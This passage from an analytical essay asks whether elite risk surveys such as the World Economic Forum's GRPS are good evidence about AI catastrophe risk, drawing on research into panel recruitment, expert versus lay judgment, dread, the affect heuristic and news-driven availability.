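The same narrow spacing makes the overall ranking sensitive to the mix of sectors. If business respondents rated AI half a point lower than everyone else did, cutting their share of the Forum's panel from 38% to 10%, roughly the UN's figure, would raise AI's average by 0.28 × 0.5, or 0.14 points. At the average spacing, that would move AI up nearly three places. So with even a modest disagreement between sectors, recruitment policy would determine whether AI ranked 5th or 2nd.

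Respondents' region makes a more visible difference. In the UN's 2024 survey, AI and other frontier technologies ranked 17th out of 28 risks overall, but made the top ten among respondents in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in Northern Africa and Western Asia. Those two groups had 90 and 71 members, while Europe and Northern America had 514. The AI category scored 31.0 for importance overall and the tenth-placed risk scored 32.6, so a panel with many more members from those two regions might have put AI in the top ten.

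The Forum runs a second poll, the Executive Opinion Survey, in which more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies choose the five risks most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years. The results from spring 2025 vary widely between neighbouring countries. AI came first in Germany but did not make the top five in Austria or Switzerland. It came first in Kuwait, second in Saudi Arabia, and third in Oman and the United Arab Emirates, but did not make the top five in Qatar or Bahrain.

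An AI catastrophe that hit Germany would hit Austria too, so these rankings can't reflect real differences in the chance of one. The executives may have been thinking of local troubles, such as jobs in a particular industry. The national panels also average fewer than 100 people, so some of the variation is probably noise. AI ranked in the top five in 20 of the 116 economies, but 30th over the same horizon in the GRPS. That contrast is hard to interpret because the surveys differ in their questions as well as their panels.

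### Putting the Forum's questions to scientists

The comparison between the GRPS and the Allianz Risk Barometer, a survey about harm to companies, has the same weakness. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, pointed out the "stark contrast" between them. Cyber risk ranked 9th in the Forum's vote on the most likely crisis of 2026 but 1st in the Allianz survey, where it was the main concern in every region.

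Future Earth, an international network of global environmental change researchers, ran a better test by putting questions modelled on the Forum's survey to scientists. The first round, in 2019, went to researchers in the natural, physical and social sciences. The network explains in *Our Approaches* that it did not design the survey to be representative even of scientists who study global change. The second round was by invitation only. It went to groups with known membership and to experts nominated by their peers or by themselves, according to Future Earth's *The 2021 Report* (2021).

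The two survey rounds led to different conclusions about how far scientists and business leaders disagree. After the first, Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Too big to ignore* described a "noticeable divergence" in how likely the two groups thought the risks were and, to some extent, how harmful. After the second, *Climate Action Failure Highlighted as Leading Global Risk by Both Scientists and Business Leaders* (Wynes, Garard, Fajardo and colleagues, 2022) found strong alignment on the risk of failing to act on climate change. Both groups had answered identical questions about the likelihood and impact of 35 risks over ten years, and both placed environmental risks among the most likely and most harmful. When asked which dangers the world might lock in during the next decade, both named climate inaction most often.

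Wynes and colleagues acknowledge that environmental experts were overrepresented on the panel, which could explain why the scientists ranked environmental risks highly. But in a statistical model that controlled for the wealth of a respondent's country, the respondent's field did not significantly predict concern about these risks. They also point out that the Forum's panel reached similar conclusions, with expertise concentrated in business and economics.

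Their check deals with only part of the problem. An economist who accepts an invitation from Future Earth is probably more interested in the environment than one who deletes it. If so, economists and ecologists on the panel could give similar answers while both differed from colleagues who never took part. The two panels could also agree because they share sources of information.

The Future Earth surveys are less helpful on AI, because the published comparisons focus on the environment and the second round predates ChatGPT. The International Science Council, a partner in the project, reports, though, that scientists rated technological risks as more likely than in earlier findings.

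### From 5% to 50%

Panels differ much more when organisers recruit people through their interest in AI risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The hosts advertised the event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both before and after the talk.

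A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, and their median answer was 5%. People who were asked the same question before Soares spoke gave a median answer in the 40–60% band. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% on a related question.

| Panel | Date | Outcome | Time limit and conditions | Median |
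|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 members of a Harvard audience (Kestin and Soares) | March 2026, before the talk | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | No time limit; AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded" | 40–60% band |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | No time limit or condition | 5% |

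A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, 25% to odds of 1 to 3, and 50% to even odds. Adopting the Harvard audience's median instead of the researchers' would therefore multiply the odds by 19.

The choice of panel does not fully explain the difference between the estimates. The Harvard respondents had to assume that outsiders would do little to stop the companies, which should raise their estimates. The safety leaders had to count catastrophes from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which should raise theirs, but only those before a set date, which should lower them. The researchers answered more than two years before the others, and AI improved a great deal in between. The Harvard respondents chose from seven ranges, while the researchers wrote in their own numbers.

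It is still surprising that the safety leaders' median was about half that of people who had come to hear a talk. If concern simply rose with knowledge of the arguments, the leaders should have been the most worried. Their answers also varied widely, from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The published results include only those who agreed to share their answers, and a slightly different guest list could have produced a noticeably different median.

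Another question at Harvard is a cleaner test, because other pollsters had used exactly the same wording. The question was whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of 1,001 US voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Growing concern over time can't explain that pattern on its own, since the students answered later than the voters and agreed much less.

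Who chose to attend the talk affected the result more than the talk itself did. According to Kestin and Soares, the audience's average estimate before the talk was 50.5%, already 34 points above the AI researchers' average of 16.2%. After the talk, it rose to 56.9%. Within the audience, people who worked or studied at a university gave much the same estimates as those who didn't, and people who knew the arguments well were initially about as worried as newcomers. These subgroups were small, but the results suggest that attending the event predicted people's views better than their profession or knowledge did.

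### Are elites better informed?

Job titles also seem to matter less in politics than one might expect. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined the results of 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and analysed 43 years of surveys on both groups' foreign policy opinions. Elites responded to the experiments more like the public than political scientists tend to assume. Many of the differences in attitudes came from basic demographics, not expertise in the subject.

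A demographic difference in worry can easily be mistaken for expertise. Suppose 60% of men over fifty with degrees worry about some risk, compared with 40% of everyone else. A panel drawn mostly from the first group will report more worry than the public, even if its members have learned nothing relevant from running companies or ministries. Detecting expertise would require comparing executives with non-executives of the same age, sex and education, and the GRPS has no such comparison group.

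Kertzer's findings are a reason not to assume that a senior position brings special insight. They don't show that executives are ignorant about AI, because his subjects were political elites and most of the issues had little to do with technology. The experiments also tested whether elites and citizens react differently to the same information, not which group is right. AXA's 2026 results are consistent with this caution, since its experts ranked AI 1st and the public ranked it 2nd. Anyone who has already taken the public's concern into account should not change their estimate much more on learning that insurance professionals share it.

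Powerful people are worth surveying even if they know no more than others. Wynes and colleagues argue that business leaders and senior scientists steer investment and research, so their opinions indicate where money and effort will go. They cite evidence that companies that feel more exposed to natural hazards spend more on protection. By the same reasoning, AI's rise in the rankings may help predict spending on AI safety or support for regulation, which could change the chance of a catastrophe.

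Some members of elite panels probably have inside knowledge. An executive at an AI company may have seen tests of an unreleased model, and a security official may have read reports of incidents that never became public. But a simple average gives their knowledge very little weight. If 20 of the 1,105 people who rated severity in the GRPS had such knowledge, and they all gave AI a 7 instead of the average 5.28, they would raise its score by 20 × 1.72 ÷ 1,105, or about 0.03 points. That is less than the average gap between adjacent places in the ranking. Since the Forum already asks respondents about their expertise, it could separately publish the ratings of those who work on AI.

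## Do the rankings reflect dread?

How risky something feels often differs from how many deaths it causes. Cars kill far more people than nuclear power stations, yet many people find the power stations more frightening. Psychologists use the word *dread* for the qualities that make a hazard feel worse: nobody can control it, it could kill many people at once, it is usually fatal, and its victims did not choose to face it. An AI catastrophe would have all of these qualities. If executives rate AI as severe because they dread it, their ratings would be poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, since they would rate it as severe even if a catastrophe was unlikely.

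### Thirty hazards

The standard method for studying dread goes back to *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). It is now called the *psychometric paradigm*, and it treats perceived risk as something that rating scales can measure, much as psychologists measure personality.

A year later, the same researchers published another study. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how four groups of people judged the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including power mowers, handguns and nuclear power. Each person ranked the items, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest item. The researchers then compared each group's average scores with estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30 items.

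| Group | Members | Rank of nuclear power | Correlation between perceived risk and annual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 40 | 1st | 0.62 |
| Students | 30 | 1st | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 25 | 8th | 0.56 |
| Risk experts | 15 | 20th | 0.92 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Annual deaths accounted for about 85% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only 25% to 38% in the other groups' scores. The Active Club, whose members were business and professional people, is the most interesting comparison for elite risk surveys. Its members were less worried about nuclear power than the other lay groups were, but their scores followed deaths no more closely than those groups' scores did.

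Everyone also rated the 30 items on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or after a delay, and how well science understands it. Lay people's risk scores were closely related to their ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal. These ratings, combined with the respondents' own estimates of deaths in a normal year and a disastrous year, predicted the scores of the League members and students with a correlation of 0.95. The experts' scores were not related to any of the nine characteristics.

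The estimates for a disastrous year suggest that people who feared nuclear power disagreed with the official experts about the facts, and not only in their feelings. Almost 40% of respondents thought nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people in such a year, and over a quarter thought it would kill at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. The official figures were also open to doubt, since a review group reporting to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated its margins of error.

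### From nine scales to two

Many of the nine characteristics overlap. For example, people who call a risk involuntary usually also call it uncontrollable. *Factor analysis* is a way to find a few underlying scales, called factors, that can replace many overlapping ones without losing much information.

Suppose people rate hazards on three scales, and every pair of scales has a correlation of 0.7. Putting the scales in the same units and averaging them would give a single score that accounts for (1 + 0.7 + 0.7) ÷ 3, or 80%, of the variation in the ratings. An analyst could then describe each hazard with one number instead of three. If the scales were uncorrelated, the score would account for only a third of the variation, and there would be no good reason to merge them.

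In *Rating the Risks*, two factors could represent all nine characteristics, and they appeared to be the same for every group. Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, *Perception of Risk*, made the two-factor picture famous by plotting 81 hazards on a chart. The horizontal axis was dread, and the vertical axis was "unknown", which covers risks that are new, hard to observe, delayed in their effects or poorly understood. Nuclear reactor accidents were far to the right and fairly high up. Bicycles were in the opposite corner, because cyclists choose to ride, know what can go wrong and rarely kill anyone else. The further right a hazard was, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted governments to regulate it, while its position on the vertical axis mattered much less.

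Later tests have largely supported the two factors. In *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), ratings of catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences consistently grouped together, as did the two "unknown" ratings. But for half of the risks, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. A person could therefore think of AI as hard to control without dreading it much.

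### Are experts different?

The main support for the idea that experts judge risk by the evidence, and that dread sways only the public, is weak. It comes from the judgments of 15 experts in 1979. If the idea is right, a panel of experts would be a good way to avoid the influence of dread.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, criticize these comparisons because most of the studies never checked whether anyone's judgments were correct, and none matched the experts and the public on characteristics such as age, sex and education, which are strongly correlated with perceived risk. The two groups also differed in a later study of the millennium bug, where 93% of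 the experts and 63% of the public were men, and 88% of the experts and 41% of the public were highly educated.

Another objection to the early work comes from the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, who points out in *Gene Technology in the Eyes of the Public and Experts* (2004) that nobody could have been an expert on everything from nuclear power to mountain climbing. He also puts the number of experts at 12, although *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) gives 15, the original figure. Either number is very small for a conclusion about experts in general.

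The result may also reflect how the experts defined "risk" more than it reflects good judgment. They seem to have taken it to mean annual deaths, which they would have known or been able to estimate for most of the list. An AI catastrophe has no annual death toll, so an expert who uses that definition has to fall back on the same kind of judgment as everyone else.

Better-designed studies find that experience helps people judge risk in at least some jobs. Wright and colleagues compared insurance underwriters with students. According to Thomson and colleagues, the underwriters did only modestly better, and both groups made similar overestimates. Thomson and colleagues themselves tested 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots and 28 trainees, all men with the same schooling. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The experienced pilots' ratings matched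 the true relative frequencies better. Trainees gave significantly higher ratings to five kinds of incident, including lightning strikes (69 against 49) and collisions with birds (46 against 30).

The pilots had unusually good opportunities to learn. After every accident, a committee investigated the causes and sent a report to all units, and the pilots discussed it. Thomson and colleagues draw on Bolger and Wright, who argue that expert judgment is likely to be good when the task resembles the expert's daily work and the expert gets useful feedback. When neither condition holds, there is no reason to expect professionals to do better than people with no experience. Most respondents to the World Economic Forum's GRPS don't work on advanced AI, and nobody has had feedback on a prediction of AI catastrophe. On this account, whatever influences the public's judgments would influence theirs too,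 despite their seniority.

There is little direct evidence about elites. Sjöberg noted in 2004 that researchers had rarely studied politicians, business leaders or journalists. Two of the few large studies covered Swedish local and regional politicians, including some who specialised in risk management, and found that their attitudes to risk were quite similar to the public's.

### Averages and individuals

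Sjöberg's criticism extends to the psychometric paradigm as a whole. In his view, its apparent explanatory power comes from analysing averages. When researchers analysed individual answers instead, the share of variation the model explained fell from about 70% to 20%.

Averaging can produce a gap of that size by itself. Suppose dread explains 20% of the variation in each person's ratings, and the other 80% is noise that is unrelated from one person to the next. The ratio of noise to shared signal is then 4 to 1 for an individual. Averaging ten people's ratings cancels most of the noise and reduces the ratio to 0.4 to 1, so dread explains 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%, of the variation in the averaged ratings, even though it still explains only 20% of the variation in each person's.

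This is a serious problem for explaining why one executive worries about AI and another doesn't. It matters less for elite risk surveys, because their rankings are also based on averages. The GRPS averages the ratings of about a thousand people, so even a weak tendency to score dreaded risks higher could strongly affect the ranking if most respondents shared it. *Participant-focused analysis* also suggests that the original model may be able to explain differences between people if researchers add social and demographic circumstances to it.

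Sjöberg's stronger argument is that the usual questions about "dread" mainly measured people's opinions of how severe an accident would be, and that questions about severity predict perceived risk better. If so, many studies that seemed to show the influence of fear really showed that people give higher risk ratings to things they expect to do more damage. His own survey of 469 members of the Swedish public and 49 experts found that dread and novelty explained very little about the perceived risk of gene technology. Moral objections, trust in science and the belief that the technology interfered with nature explained more. The same may be true of AI, since some people object to it on moral grounds too, but concerns about genetically modified food may have little in common with fear of losing control to machines.

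### Where AI falls

Few studies have asked people to rate AI on the full set of psychometric scales. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community* (2026) describes AI as a typical example of a novel hazard that people feel they have little control over. That would place it towards the "unknown" end of one axis and probably towards the dread end of the other. However, this description comes from theory. The study used a Pew Research Center survey of US adults to group people by how they saw AI's risks and benefits, and then compared the groups' concerns about road safety.

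The Basel Risk Norms are closer to what is needed. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* introduced these ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, vaccination and nuclear energy. People rated each source on its overall riskiness and on the nine classic characteristics. The ratings show how AI compares with hundreds of other hazards, but "artificial intelligence" is a broad label. It covers both a chatbot that someone chooses to use for work, which is a familiar, voluntary and rarely fatal risk, and a system that escapes human control, which would be at the other extreme on nearly every scale. An average rating for AI mixes the two in unknown proportions, as the single AI entry in the GRPS does.

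People also don't seem to worry most about the most frightening AI risk. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments that showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different portrayals of AI's risks. According to DIZH, a digital research programme in Zurich, participants were more concerned about immediate problems such as job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity. The University of Zurich reports that this concern persisted even after people read apocalyptic warnings. If dread alone determined concern, participants should have worried most about extinction. They may have thought it unlikely or far off, which would mean that they took probability into account.

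### Checking the GRPS for dread

The GRPS rankings are a rough test of whether dread determines the severity scores. If it does, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and hazards should be near the top, because exposure to them is involuntary, victims can't control them, and they can kill millions. Over a two-year horizon, the panel ranked them far below misinformation and online harms, neither of which is a typical dread risk.

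Dread also makes it hard to explain why AI ranks 30th over two years but 5th over ten. If respondents had a fixed image of AI as uncontrollable and catastrophic, that would have raised its score over both horizons. The ranks fit better with the Forum's suggestion that respondents see AI's dangers as still some way off.

Dread could still have contributed to the ten-year score. People know less about the next ten years than about the next two, so feelings may influence their long-term answers more. Respondents may also have pictured different things for each period, such as faulty chatbots in 2027 and runaway machines in 2035. The test counts against dread as the main explanation of the whole ranking, but it does not show how much dread added to AI's ten-year score of 5.28.

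### Why executives may understate the danger

Feelings can also make a technology seem safer than it is. People often judge a technology by whether they like it, a shortcut psychologists call the *affect heuristic*. Those who like nuclear power tend to see its benefits as large and its risks as small, and those who dislike it do the reverse. But actual risks and benefits often go together, because few people would tolerate a dangerous technology that was also useless.

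Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this explanation in 2000, in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*. In one experiment they made some participants answer quickly, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on their feelings. This strengthened the tendency to see high benefits and low risks together. In another experiment they told people about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, but not both. Participants who learned that the benefits were large tended to lower their estimate of the risks.

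Sjöberg doubts that emotion is responsible. He thinks researchers relabelled ordinary attitudes, which correlate strongly with perceived risk, as "affect". Either way, readers of an elite survey face the same problem. An executive whose company makes money from AI probably views it favourably, and that view may lower her rating of its dangers.

Responsibility for a risk seems to have a similar effect. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (Sjöberg, 2006) concludes that experts perceive most risks much as the public does, but see the risks they manage as drastically smaller. CARISMAND, a European project on culture and disaster risk, describes an example from Sjöberg's earlier work with Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg. Experts on nuclear waste and radiation gave low ratings to every hazard connected with nuclear technology, but rated radon, a naturally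 occurring radioactive gas, as highly as the public did. If their knowledge of radiation fully explained the low ratings, they should have rated radon low too.

*Radiation risk perception* used a larger sample and also found a gap between specialists and the public, comparing 332 people regularly exposed to radiation at work with 1,020 members of the public. It is hard to tell from such a gap whether the specialists are complacent or the public is too worried. Comparing specialists with each other is more informative, because they share much of the same training. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found that toxicologists in industry, universities and government differed in their judgments of chemical risks. In Slovic's later summary, those employed by industry saw chemicals as more benign. The job may not have caused the opinion, since people may choose employers that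 suit their views, but a panel of industry toxicologists would have given a more reassuring answer either way.

These findings suggest that executives at AI companies would give lower ratings than equally knowledgeable people elsewhere. The prediction is weaker for executives in other industries, because most of them use AI without being responsible for its most dangerous forms, and some have reason to fear it as a competitor. Allianz's risk managers ranked AI second even though managing such risks is their job, but their job also includes drawing attention to risks. Some AI executives might even overstate the danger, because describing AI as powerful enough to end the world could also attract investment.

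The biases could cancel out in a survey average even if nobody's opinion were sound. Suppose dread adds half a point to everyone's severity rating, and enthusiasm takes a full point off the ratings of the half who profit from AI. The average would be the same as without either bias. If the share of enthusiasts then fell from a half to a quarter, AI's score would rise by a quarter of a point, even if the chance of a catastrophe hadn't changed. At the average spacing in the GRPS ranking, that would be enough to move AI up about five places.

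### When dread is reasonable

Analysts would be wrong to subtract dread as an error, because a severe AI failure might be uncontrollable, irreversible and catastrophic, and people have good reason to care about that. The review *High impact low probability events* makes the general point that laypeople consider more than expected deaths, including whether anyone can control a hazard and what it would mean for future generations. Calling them irrational for this assumes that only expected deaths matter.

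In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains that risk analysts usually multiply the harm from each possible accident by its probability and add up the results. He quotes a calculation for a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of one in 100 million per reactor-year. Its expected toll is 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year, or about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. This method gives one disaster that kills 50,000 people the same weight as 50,000 separate accidents that each kill one. Someone can get the numbers right and still think the single disaster is worse, because it would also destroy a city.

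Even on the analysts' definition, an unlikely AI catastrophe could deserve a high rating. The world has about eight billion people, so a 0.1% chance of human extinction means about eight million expected deaths. Few of the risks on the Forum's list are likely to kill that many people in a decade. An executive who thought carefully about expected harm might therefore give AI a 7 while being 99.9% sure that it would not cause human extinction.

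This is a defense of the executive's judgment, but it doesn't make the score more useful as evidence of probability. A certain loss of eight million lives and a one in a thousand chance of losing eight billion have the same expected toll. A severity score that followed expected harm perfectly would be the same for both. Such a score might still help a government decide how much to spend on prevention.

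Control is a partial exception, because it affects probability as well as severity. The chance of a catastrophe is the chance that a dangerous failure begins, multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it. If a dangerous failure has a 10% chance of beginning, and people would fail to stop 1% of such failures, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. If they would fail to stop 20%, it is 2%. Someone who calls AI "uncontrollable" may be making a claim about how often people would fail to stop a dangerous failure, and that claim could be well informed.

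The classic psychometric question about control, from Fischhoff and colleagues, asks how far people exposed to a risk could avoid death through their own skill or care, so it is not designed to capture such claims. An airline passenger can do almost nothing to prevent a crash, but flying is very safe because pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers can do a great deal. An executive may feel as powerless over AI as the passenger does over the plane, but that feeling is weak evidence of whether AI developers could shut down a dangerous system.

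### Data that would separate dread from probability

To find out what AI's severity score reflects, a survey would have to measure its possible ingredients separately. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* describes how older theories of risk perception focused on beliefs about likelihood and severity, while some later ones treated feelings such as fear as a separate part. A survey could ask executives for all three: the probability of a defined event within ten years, the harm it would do if it happened, and the classic dread ratings. An analyst could then fit an equation of this form to the individual answers:

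**severity rating = a + b × probability + c × harm + d × dread**

Each of *b*, *c* and *d* measures how much the rating changes when its ingredient changes and the others stay the same. If *b* were large and *d* close to zero, a high severity score would mean that respondents thought a catastrophe was fairly likely. We could learn nothing about their probabilities from the score if *b* were close to zero, however expert they were.

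Sjöberg's criticism makes this harder in practice, because if people who dread AI also expect it to do enormous harm, the equation can't easily separate *c* from *d*. An experiment would be more reliable. The organisers could give two random halves of the panel the same account of an AI accident, with the same probability and number of deaths, but tell only one half that the victims had not agreed to take the risk. A higher severity rating from that half would show the effect of lack of consent, which is one part of dread. A question about how much of each respondent's income depends on AI would give a similar check on enthusiasm.

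The GRPS, the Allianz Risk Barometer and AXA's survey publish neither dread ratings nor probabilities of an AI catastrophe. The United Nations survey comes closer because it covers likelihood as well as severity, but it doesn't measure dread. The Forum's 2009 assessment had separate bands for probability and deaths, two of the three measures needed, but it didn't include AI.

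## Do the rankings follow the news and other people's opinions?

Executives who fill in a risk survey have usually read the news that week, and many have seen last year's results. Either could move AI up the ranking even if the chance of a catastrophe hasn't changed. People think of a risk more easily when the news covers it heavily, and they are more likely to worry about it if they know others do.

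### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this habit *availability* in *Availability* (1973). In one of their experiments, people heard a list of 39 names, with either 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men or the reverse. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly said that the sex with the more famous names had more names on the list. They could remember more of the famous names, so those seemed more numerous. The habit usually works, because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it fails when something else, such as fame, makes the examples memorable.

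Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for the same error in judgments of danger by asking people how many Americans died each year from 41 causes (*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, 1978). About 80% thought accidents killed more people than strokes, although strokes killed almost twice as many. Respondents also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many, and that botulism killed more than lightning, which killed about 50 times as many.

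For *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), Combs and Slovic counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers, one in Massachusetts and one in Oregon. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents did, but the papers printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. The causes of death whose frequency people overestimated also tended to get heavy coverage. Combs and Slovic warned that this did not prove the papers had misled anyone, because editors also print what their readers already care about.

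In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) questioned the mechanism. They tested four explanations of how people decide which of two causes kills more people, and two did about equally well. One was a form of availability in which the examples came from people's own family, friends and acquaintances. The other assumed that people have a fair sense of how common each cause is but that uncertainty pulls their estimates towards the middle, which doesn't involve availability.

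The second explanation can produce errors like those of 1978 even if news coverage has no effect. Suppose three causes kill 10, 1,000 and 100,000 people a year, and people's guesses fall halfway between the truth and the middle figure on a logarithmic scale. They will guess 100, 1,000 and 10,000, overestimating deaths from the rarest cause and underestimating deaths from the most common one, each by a factor of ten.

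Neither explanation transfers easily to an AI catastrophe. Nobody has an acquaintance who died in one, and people can't have a sense of how often they happen because none has. Executives must get their impressions from other sources, and the news is probably a large one. So the dispute over causes of death doesn't rule out that coverage influences opinions about AI more than it influenced opinions about strokes.

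### What the news reports about AI

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from these influences. *Operational Research* (2023), a review of methods for analysing decisions, concludes that mental shortcuts distort how both experts and laypeople perceive risk, and that media reports amplify or weaken those perceptions. It describes the *social amplification of risk* framework, in which a danger can seem larger or smaller as people with different worldviews pass on information about it.

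Most news about AI's dangers concerns harms far short of catastrophe. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news reports from around the world by type of risk and found that societal risks were the most common, with legal and rights-related risks generally second. Outlets on the political fringes, both left and right, reported more on AI's risks than outlets in the centre. An executive who reads only mainstream papers may therefore read less about AI's dangers than many other people do.

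*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage of AI with research papers on AI risk. Malicious use was the second most common category in the news and the third in the papers. Misinformation was also more prominent in the news than in the papers, where it ranked seventh. Technical problems, such as safety failures in AI systems, were more prominent in the papers. If news coverage pushed AI up the elite rankings before the autumn of 2026, it probably did so mostly by making people think of fraud, fake videos and lost jobs, which would be a poor reason to raise an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

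### After the pandemic

Pandemics are a useful test of availability because attention to them has fallen sharply while the danger has not obviously changed. In the United Nations' 2026 survey, biorisks and new pandemics fell further in perceived importance than any other risk. The UN comments that six years after Covid-19, "attention has shifted".

Something similar had already happened in the World Economic Forum's GRPS. Iannuzzi Zubler (2024), who works for the insurer Zurich, pointed out in *How misperceptions of risk could undermine global risk resilience* that infectious disease had dropped from 6th place to 23rd in two years. She argues that the risk of an epidemic had stayed roughly flat, and that people rate a risk as more likely when they have just lived through it, then forget.

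The drop of 17 places overstates the change. The Forum's 2022 ranking covered ten years, while the 23rd place was for two years, so infectious disease's ten-year rank in 2024, which was 19th, is a fairer comparison. The Forum also changed its method between the two surveys. Covid was still killing large numbers of people when respondents answered the 2022 survey, so part of their concern was about an emergency already under way, and it was reasonable to worry less once it ended.

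The UN result is harder to explain this way. The UN's first survey, in early 2024, came after the World Health Organization had declared the Covid emergency over, and concern still fell by 2026. New vaccines and better monitoring might justify some of the decline, and the two UN panels had different members, but fading memory is a simple explanation that fits well.

The same mechanism could make elites too relaxed about AI. If a few years passed without a dramatic incident, AI might fall in the rankings while the systems became more dangerous. Iannuzzi Zubler makes a similar complaint about weapons of mass destruction, which had "almost fallen off the radar" even though more states had nuclear weapons and the largest powers had failed to renew arms control treaties.

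### Climate and trade in the 2026 rankings

The World Economic Forum's latest GRPS shows large movements in a single year. In its ranking of risks over the next two years, "geoeconomic confrontation" rose eight places to 1st after a year of uncertainty about trade policy. Economic downturn and inflation also rose eight places each. Critical change to Earth systems fell seven places to 24th, and biodiversity loss fell five to 26th.

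According to the World Economic Forum, the severity scores of all the environmental risks also fell, so the decline was absolute as well as relative. Respondents rated environmental dangers over the next two years as less severe than the previous year's panel had, although the last three years had been the warmest on record.

By 2025, news coverage of climate change had also fallen far below its peak between 2021 and 2023. It kept falling after the survey. MeCCO's *We hope for the best but we prepare for the worst* (2026), a monthly count by a group that tracks climate news, found 42% less newspaper coverage in January 2026 than in January 2025. Coverage and concern therefore both fell, and neither followed the temperature record.

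This is suggestive, but it is only one year, and other explanations are possible. Respondents may have thought, defensibly, that trade wars and armed conflict would do more damage by 2028 than a slightly warmer climate. Trade conflict was in the news because governments were imposing tariffs. Some large movements also have no obvious connection with the news. For example, crime and illicit economic activity fell 14 places on the ten-year list, to 29th.

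Public concern about climate change is also steadier than news coverage alone would predict. In AXA's 2026 survey, climate change was still the public's top risk and ranked first in every age group, according to Ipsos.

The ten-year rankings changed less than the two-year ones. Extreme weather and biodiversity loss kept the top two places for 2036, and critical change to Earth systems came third. AI rose from 6th to 5th. The panel's general outlook also changed less over ten years than over two. The World Economic Forum found that the share expecting a turbulent or stormy world over the next two years rose by 14 percentage points, to 50%, while the share expecting one over ten years fell by five points, to 57%.

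A year of alarming news seems to have changed respondents' views of the near future much more than their views of 2036. For AI, the change was in the vote on the most likely crisis of the coming year. AI's ten-year rank, which is more relevant to catastrophe, does not seem to result from the latest headlines, though it could still result from many years of them.

### Looking for a direct test

No published study appears to correlate the rankings in an elite risk survey with the amount of news coverage each risk received. The closest is *Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports* (Niu, Korniss and Szymanski, 2019), which covers the links between risks instead of their rankings. The Forum used to ask its experts which risks were connected, and published the answers as a network of 29 risks and 170 links. Niu and colleagues built a second network from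 news events summarised on Wikipedia between 2000 and 2014, linking two risks when events of both kinds occurred in the same news story.

The news network had 224 links, and 121 of them were also in the Forum's. So the news contained 71% of the connections that the experts had made. This is less impressive than it sounds, because both networks had so many links that they would have overlapped a great deal by accident. There are 29 × 28 ÷ 2, or 406, possible pairs of risks. If the two sets of links had nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap would be

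170 × 224 ÷ 406 ≈ 94

The actual overlap was 27 links larger. Experts' ideas about risk had something in common with the news, but that could be because both described the same world.

Asset bubbles, terrorist attacks and extreme weather had more links in the news network, while the Forum's experts saw more connections for biodiversity loss, deflation and "adverse consequences of technological advances". Niu and colleagues describe the risks in the experts' group as often new or emerging concerns. At least in the early 2010s, then, the panel was not simply repeating the news about technology. The study can't show whether that is still true now that AI is in the news every day.

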